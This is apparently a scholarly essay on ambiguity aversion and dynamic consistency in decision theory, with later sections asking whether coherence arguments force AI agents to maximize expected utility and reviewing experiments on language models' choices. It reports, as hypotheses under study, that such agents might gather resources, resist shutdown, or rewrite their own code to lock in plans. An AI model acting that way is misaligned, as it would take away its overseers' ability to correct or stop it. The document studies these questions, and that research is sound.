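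The same repair does no better in the signal example. The enlarged set allows the signal to be right with any probability from 0 to 8/9, so the agent can no longer rely on the probability being 0.8, as it was under every original prior. It plans from the beginning to bet against the signal, and does so. The agent is dynamically consistent but wins with probability only 0.2 under each original prior.

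Siniscalchi notes that economists use this approach more than the others. It lets them solve problems by ordinary backward induction and still allows ambiguity aversion at each decision point. But the priors the agent may hold depend on what it is going to learn. If the news were whether the ball is amber, the original set would already be rectangular and the agent could keep Ellsberg's choices. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that learning whether a ball is green is not unusual, and that a theory of rational choice should specify how to respond to such news instead of excluding it.

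### Sticking to the plan

A resolute agent keeps dynamic consistency and gives up consequentialism. The economist Mark Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen defended this approach for choices with known probabilities, and Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff developed it for ambiguity. The agent chooses its best plan at the start and then updates its beliefs so that the plan stays optimal. In the signal example, it follows the signal and wins with probability 0.8. Because the agent can carry out any plan it makes, free information never hurts it.

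Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a resolute agent responds to sunk costs. In their example, a correct bet on amber or blue pays 10, and for a fee the agent can also receive 10 if the ball is green. If the fee is 3, the agent does best to pay it and plan to bet on blue, which is worth about 3.7, compared with 3.3 for not paying and betting on amber. If the fee is above 10/3, the agent does not pay and bets on amber. Once the agent learns that the ball is not green, it can neither recover the fee nor win the green prize, so the bets it faces after paying differ from those it faces after not paying only by the amount of the fee. Yet it bets on blue if it paid and on amber if it didn't.

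Hanany and Klibanoff's rule produces this behaviour by discarding priors that would lead the agent to abandon its plan. After paying the fee, the agent drops every prior that gives blue a probability below 1/6. After the news, its probability for blue ranges from 1/3 to 2/3, just enough to make blue as good a bet as amber. An agent that did not pay would keep all its priors, and its range would be 0 to 2/3. Al-Najjar and Weinstein see no reason other than consistency for two agents with the same evidence to hold different beliefs. They also find the rule circular, because people update their beliefs to decide what to do, whereas here the decision determines the beliefs.

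Siniscalchi does not find the sunk-cost objection compelling. The fee affects the later bet only by determining which plan is best, and the approach is designed to let later preferences depend on the plan. Siniscalchi worries instead that the same news about the same urn can remove ambiguity in one decision tree but not in another. Suppose the urn holds 30 amber balls and at most 30 blue ones, and the agent will bet on amber or blue if the ball is not green. If green pays 1, betting on blue is among the best plans. To keep it optimal after "not green", the agent must discard every prior except the one with 30 balls of each colour, so it no longer perceives any ambiguity. If green pays 0, the best plan is to bet on amber, and the agent keeps all its priors, so the ambiguity remains.

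The example uses a tie between the two bets when green pays 1, but Siniscalchi shows that allowing slightly more than 30 blue balls breaks the tie and still removes nearly all the ambiguity. If ambiguity is a lack of information, as Ellsberg thought, it should not depend on a prize the agent can no longer win. A resolute agent could reply that it learned nothing new about the urn and is only carrying out a plan it still endorses. This reply justifies the agent's actions better than it justifies the beliefs that Hanany and Klibanoff's rule assigns to the agent.

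### Which contingencies count

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the conflict results from applying dynamic consistency to the wrong decision tree. An agent plans for the situations it expects it might face, which may differ from those in the theorist's tree.

Hill's example is an investor in a drug company that is running trials. The product will perform regularly with probability 1/3, and the investor does not know how the rest divides between good and bad, so the problem has the same structure as the urn. The standard argument treats the investor's initial choice as a plan for the case where the company reveals that the result is "not bad". But the company might publish the full results, or nothing. An investor who thinks it may publish nothing has to plan for that case too, and might prefer one asset after "not bad" and the other if nothing is published.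 Either initial choice then matches what the investor would want in one of those cases, so neither violates dynamic consistency as Hill defines it.

Hill proves that if the investor does expect to hear exactly "bad" or "not bad", dynamic consistency requires beliefs of essentially the rectangular kind, which rule out Ellsberg's choices. Hill concludes that an investor who makes those choices must have a different tree in mind. By the same approach, Hill argues that an ambiguity-averse agent refuses information only if accepting it would compromise other information the agent expected to receive, so the refused information was not really free.

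This helps when people are unsure what they will learn, as they usually are outside a laboratory. It helps less with Siniscalchi's urn, where the agent knows it will learn only whether the ball is green. For that agent, Hill's proposal has much the same effect as Epstein and Schneider's. If someone understands the tree and still makes Ellsberg's choices, Hill has to say they are not really using that tree, which makes dynamic consistency very hard to refute by observing choices.

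### When the set of priors is rebuilt

All these proposals start from one set of priors and then update or restrict it. Statisticians often estimate a new set each time data arrive instead. Yan (2026), in *The Price of Relearning*, shows that this creates a second source of reversals. Suppose the probability of high demand is initially between 0.3 and 0.7, and a signal that is right 80% of the time indicates high demand. Prior-by-prior updating gives a range of about 0.63 to 0.90. A fresh estimate might give 0.7 to 0.9. Consider a bet that pays 1 if demand is high and loses 1 if it is low. Its worst-case value is 0.26 under the updated set and 0.4 under the new one. An agent that could take a sure 0.3 instead would plan to take it, but would choose the bet after making the new estimate.

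An agent could therefore value a plan in three ways: once at the start, as if it could commit to the plan; by working backward with updated priors; or with a fresh set of priors at each date. The first two agree if the set of priors is rectangular. Yan notes that a set of priors about a single fixed but unknown quantity is generally not rectangular, because what the agent learns at one step is relevant to all later steps. Treating each step separately replaces the original model with a different one.

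Updated and rebuilt sets agree only under demanding conditions. With two states, Bayes' rule shifts every prior's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities) by the same amount, so the updated range keeps its width on that scale. A rebuilt set must keep that width too if it is to match the updated set for every possible piece of evidence. In the demand example, the rebuilt set is narrower. Yan proves more generally that, if the evidence is rich enough, three things cannot all hold: the agent has some ambiguity, its rebuilt sets always match the updated ones, and its set shrinks to a single distribution that gives every state a positive probability. An agent that wants its estimates to become more precise must therefore accept some inconsistency with its earlier evaluations. Consistent planning allows this because Siniscalchi's main theorems permit any updating rule, but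 the agent must foresee how it will re-estimate.

### What people do

Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain the choices people make in Ellsberg's urn problems as a sensible habit used in the wrong place. Someone who offers a bet often knows more about the odds than the person who takes it, or can influence them, so people learn to avoid bets with unknown odds. The habit persists in the laboratory, where nobody can tamper with the urn. They cite an experiment by Yoram Halevy in which 80% of subjects were ambiguity averse and 84% failed to reduce lotteries with several stages to their overall odds. Of those who did reduce them, 96% were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of the others were averse to it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein take this as a sign that ambiguity aversion reflects limited skill with probabilities. But some of these subjects may have calculated the odds correctly and still disliked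 lotteries with several stages. Siniscalchi finds it hard to believe that so many subjects, across countries and age groups, misapply a habit.

Another experiment, *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* (2021), examines whether subjects who depart from expected utility violate dynamic consistency or consequentialism, and whether they do so as part of a conscious plan. The answers separate naive, sophisticated and resolute subjects, and so can show which theory describes them best. To apply Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test of rationality, an experimenter would have to explain the reversal to the subjects and let them choose again.

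## Does coherence over time force an AI agent to maximize expected utility?

Writers on AI safety often argue that a sufficiently capable AI agent will maximize expected utility, whatever its designers intended. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made early versions of this coherence argument, which has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent that does not act as if it maximizes expected utility will sometimes end up with a dominated result, one that is worse by its own standards than something it could have had.
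2. Capable AI agents will avoid dominated results.
3. Capable AI agents will therefore act as if they maximize expected utility.

Many of these writers go on to infer that such agents will gather resources and resist shutdown.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, presents a recent version of this argument. It starts from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about lotteries with known probabilities. If an agent's preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and independent, the agent acts as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function. Levine points to "selection against exploitable inconsistencies" as a reason an AI agent would have such preferences. An agent with cyclic preferences will pay to trade around the cycle and end up poorer, so competition may favour agents that look like maximizers. Levine adds that developers mostly train agents by reinforcement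 learning, which scores actions with a numerical reward, though a trained agent need not adopt that reward as its goal.

The theorem connects the four axioms to a utility function but doesn't cover dominated results. The first premise therefore needs a separate argument for each axiom, and Levine's trading cycle covers only transitivity. The best-known objection concerns completeness. An agent may have no preference between A and B without being indifferent, so that it still has no preference when a dollar is added to A. Someone might then get it to trade A for B, and B for A minus a dollar. But the agent can avoid this loss by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

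Some researchers even want AI agents to violate these axioms. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study an AI assistant that infers a person's preferences from their choices. They prove that the assistant will always stay under the supervision of a fully rational person, but not necessarily of one who makes errors. People may choose differently on different days between options they can't compare, and the assistant will mistake this for error. Benavoli and colleagues therefore drop completeness. They also drop continuity, so that an instruction to shut down can take absolute priority over any gain on the assistant's task.

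Siniscalchi's agents instead violate only the sure-thing principle, the counterpart of independence when probabilities are unknown. Their preferences over plans are complete and transitive, and under MEU they are also continuous. Siniscalchi writes about decision makers in general, so any conclusion about AI agents is an inference from the theorems.

### Three meanings of coherence

"Coherent over time" can mean that an agent's preferences at different times never conflict, which is dynamic consistency. It can mean that the agent does what it planned. Or it can mean that the agent's conduct is not statewise dominated, so no plan in the decision tree gives a better outcome in every state.

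An expected-utility agent that updates by Bayes' rule has all three properties, so it is easy to mistake them for a single property. The other agents in this table have MEU preferences and satisfy reduction. "Yes" means the agent has the property in every decision tree.

| Agent | Preferences never conflict | Does what it planned | Never statewise dominated by a plan in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
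| Expected utility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Naive | No | No | No |
| Consistent planning | No | Yes | No |
| Resolute | Yes, because later preferences depend on the plan | Yes | Yes |

The resolute agent is coherent in all three ways and still makes Ellsberg's choices. A defender of the coherence argument must also assume consequentialism to rule this agent out. But an agent that abandons its plans to satisfy consequentialism gains no protection from dominated results.

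Even with consequentialism, dynamic consistency in one tree does not imply expected utility, because Proposition 1 gives the sure-thing principle only for events the tree can reveal. For example, an agent that bets on a draw from the urn and will learn only whether the ball is amber can be dynamically consistent and still make Ellsberg's choices.

This gap gives a general-purpose AI agent only limited room to depart from expected utility, because the agent will receive many kinds of news. Requiring dynamic consistency whatever the agent might learn implies the sure-thing principle for every event. Expected utility in Savage's sense still needs further postulates, one of which rules out preferring an umbrella to sunglasses if it rains and sunglasses to an umbrella if it doesn't.

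### Paying to remove an option

A small change to the urn tree with x = 1 creates the hardest case for consistent planning. The planner would pay up to 1/6 to remove action a, the later bet on amber. Suppose the price is 0.1.

If the planner pays, it will have to bet on blue after "not green" and gets (−0.1, 0.9, 0.9), which is worth 2/3 − 0.1, or about 0.57. That is more than the 1/2 it expects from s or the 1/3 it expects from c without the removal, so it pays. But if it had chosen c for free and then bet on blue, it would have received (0, 1, 1), 0.1 more in every state.

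This looks like a strictly dominated choice, which Siniscalchi's own minimal test of rationality forbids. Siniscalchi states that sophisticated planners, unlike naive ones, do not make such choices. Whether that is true depends on whether "c then b" was available to the planner.

In Siniscalchi's framework, the planner could not choose c followed by blue without paying, because choosing a plan means being committed to it and no free commitment to blue was available. The planner could choose s, choose c and leave both later bets open, or choose c and pay to commit to blue. A consistent planner with MEU preferences never adopts a plan that pays less in every state than another plan it would actually follow, because it would rank the other plan higher at the start.

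The naive agent cannot defend itself this way, because it pays 0.1 for an act it could have taken outright, with no later decision to get wrong.

A critic can reply that only the planner's own later preference stops it from betting on blue. This reply seems stronger for AI than for people. People usually have to live with the preferences they have, but a developer can compare designs before building anything. The developer could build an agent that pays to make itself bet on blue or one that simply bets on blue, and the second does better in every state.

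The same trick works on almost any strict preference reversal. If an agent prefers one plan now and will prefer another later, someone can offer to commit it to the first plan for a small enough fee. So if every path through the tree counts as available, a sophisticated, consequentialist agent must be dynamically consistent to avoid dominated results in general. If only the plans it would follow count as available, it can avoid dominated results even when its preferences conflict over time. The coherence argument therefore succeeds against consistent planning only if an agent's own later preferences don't count as a limit on what it can do.

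### What training would remove

A defender of the coherence argument could reply that training or competition will eliminate agents that pay such fees, however we define availability. How strong this pressure is depends on how often agents actually face such offers. The planner loses money only if someone knows its preferences and sells it the commitment, and it has no free way to commit.

Where the loss does happen, an agent can avoid it by maximizing expected utility, by being resolute, or by having a set of priors that is rectangular with respect to the information revealed in the decision tree. Competition that eliminates only agents with sure losses therefore won't favor any of these three over the others.

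Training on average reward creates a stronger pressure. Suppose developers train an agent on many urns, each with 30 amber balls and x = 1. The table shows the average reward for two possible collections of urns.

| Conduct | 40 blue balls on average | 20 blue balls on average |
|---|---|---|
| c, then a | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| c, then b | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| s | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Pay 0.1 to remove a, then b | 0.57 | 0.57 |

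With enough training, the agent should learn to bet on blue in the first case and amber in the second. It then acts as if it maximizes expected utility, with the frequencies in the training data as its probabilities. This happens because the developers score it by its average result, and does not depend on any of the three kinds of coherence. If they scored each agent by its worst urn, and some urns contained no blue balls while others contained 60, the best behavior would be to make Ellsberg's choices, "c then b" when x = 1 and "c then a" when x = 0.

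Training frequencies also don't determine what the agent should believe about an urn from an unfamiliar source. An agent that maximizes expected utility on familiar problems could still be ambiguity averse on new ones.

### Agents that bind themselves

An AI agent may be better than a person at committing to a plan. Siniscalchi mentions binding contracts and delegation to another agent or a machine as ways to commit. A software agent might write a short program that bets on blue, or change its own code. If committing is free, the urn agent gets "c then b", worth 2/3, and has no reason to pay anyone to remove an option. The conflict over time disappears, but the agent is still following its initial MEU plan and is as ambiguity averse as before.

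Someone who watches this agent solve a single problem may not be able to tell. Suppose that the feasible acts form a convex set, meaning that the agent can also choose any average of two feasible acts, for instance by tossing a coin. If the set of priors is also convex, and both sets are closed and bounded, the minimax theorem gives

max over acts of the lowest expected utility = min over priors of the highest expected utility

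Some prior in the set therefore makes the agent's MEU plan optimal under ordinary expected utility. When x = 1, any prior with at least 30 blue balls on average makes "c then b" optimal. When x = 0, any prior with at most 30 makes "c then a" optimal.

The agent's choice can depend on whether it can toss a coin. Suppose it must choose between a sure 0.3, a bet on blue and a bet on green, each bet paying 1 if it wins. It takes the sure 0.3, since either bet could be worth 0. No prior justifies this choice, because blue and green together have probability 2/3, so under any prior at least one of the bets is worth 1/3 or more. If the agent can toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on, it gets an expected 1/3 under every prior and prefers that to 0.3.

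One prior may no longer be enough to justify an agent's choices across several problems. Only a prior with an average of exactly 30 blue balls fits both of the urn agent's choices, and it makes the two bets equally good each time. But the MEU agent is not indifferent, since it would give up as much as 1/3 to bet on amber instead of blue when x = 0, and the same amount to bet on blue instead of amber when x = 1. No single prior justifies giving up that much in both cases.

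An analyst could still fit expected utility to these payments by describing the outcomes in more detail, so that winning on amber with x = 0 counts as a different prize from winning on amber with x = 1. But if outcomes can be described in unlimited detail, any behaviour fits expected utility, so the claim that AI agents will maximize it predicts nothing about what they will do.

Ambiguity aversion should do little to reassure people who worry about powerful agents. An MEU agent still pursues a goal, and extra resources often raise its worst case as well as its average. Unlike an expected-utility maximizer, it also has a reason to lock in its current plan before receiving information that it expects to change its preferences.

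### Treating many choices as one

An agent could also try to evaluate all its choices together. The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that this undermines rivals to expected utility that allow extra aversion to risk. Someone might refuse a single favourable gamble but accept a hundred independent ones as a package, because the gains and losses largely cancel out. If people judge long series of choices together, the rival theories have nearly the same practical implications as expected utility.

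H. Orri Stefánsson, another philosopher, defends the rationality of risk aversion against arguments from repeated gambles. He points out that a person who considers the gambles as a series still meets them one at a time, and may do best to refuse each one given what they expect to do later. Like consistent planners, they need some way to commit to the whole series to get its benefit.

Wide framing can weaken ambiguity aversion too. Suppose the urn agent bets twice on the same draw, once with x = 0 and once with x = 1. If it judges the bets separately, it prefers amber in the first and blue in the second. Together these choices pay (1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 1) = (1, 1, 1). The opposite choices pay (0, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 1), which is the same total. An agent that adds up its winnings is therefore indifferent between the two pairs, and would no longer pay anything to make Ellsberg's choices.

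The effect depends on the two bets offsetting each other. If the agent faces a hundred urns and knows nothing that connects their contents, it must allow for the possibility that none contains a blue ball. Betting on blue in all hundred, with x = 0, is still worth 0, while betting on amber is worth about 33. Thoma's argument seems weaker against ambiguity aversion than against risk aversion, because repetition averages out luck when the odds are known but doesn't reveal unknown odds.

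### How language models choose

Experiments on language models give some evidence about whether more capable systems move towards expected utility. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put classic questions from psychology to twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Six questions concerned preferences, including one from Ellsberg, and ten concerned beliefs. On the preference questions, larger and newer models departed further from expected utility and answered more like people. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. On the belief questions, larger and newer models were more often correct. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten.

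Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may explain the human-like preferences. Telling a model to act as a rational investor who uses expected utility made its answers only modestly more rational. These results count against a simple link between capability and expected utility, though the models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are far more capable. The totals also combine answers to Ellsberg's question with answers to five others.

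*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) measures ambiguity aversion more directly. The experimenters had small open models, including versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, choose between a gamble with known 50/50 odds and an urn with unknown odds. Most models chose the known gamble nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. One of the two methods the experimenters used to steer the models towards sadness made Qwen3-4B and a version of Olmo3-7B less averse to the unknown urn.

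This choice alone does not violate the sure-thing principle. An expected-utility agent would also avoid the urn if it thought its chance of winning there was below one half. To rule out this explanation, an experimenter would have to let the model bet on the other colour as well, or use both of Ellsberg's pairs.

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, measures how closely choices follow expected utility, on a scale from random choice to perfect maximization. Helzner gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet insurance claims to prioritize and Ellsberg-style urn gambles, and varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Helzner detected a structured effect of temperature on sensitivity in two of the four model-task combinations. Helzner states that this is not a test for ambiguity aversion, because the statistical model assumes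 that the agent values options by expected utility. Fitting maxmin expected utility (MEU) is harder, because taking the lowest value over a set of priors creates kinks that the estimation method cannot easily handle.

The urn tree in which the agent can pay to remove a could help show which kind of agent a model resembles. With x = 1, a consistent planner pays. A naive agent chooses c for free, intending to bet on blue, and then bets on amber. A resolute agent chooses c for free and bets on blue. An expected-utility agent never pays, and unless it considers amber and blue equally likely, it bets on the same colour whether x is 0 or 1. The experimenter would need to ask for the model's plan in advance, because an expected-utility agent that thinks amber is more likely makes the same bets as a naive one.
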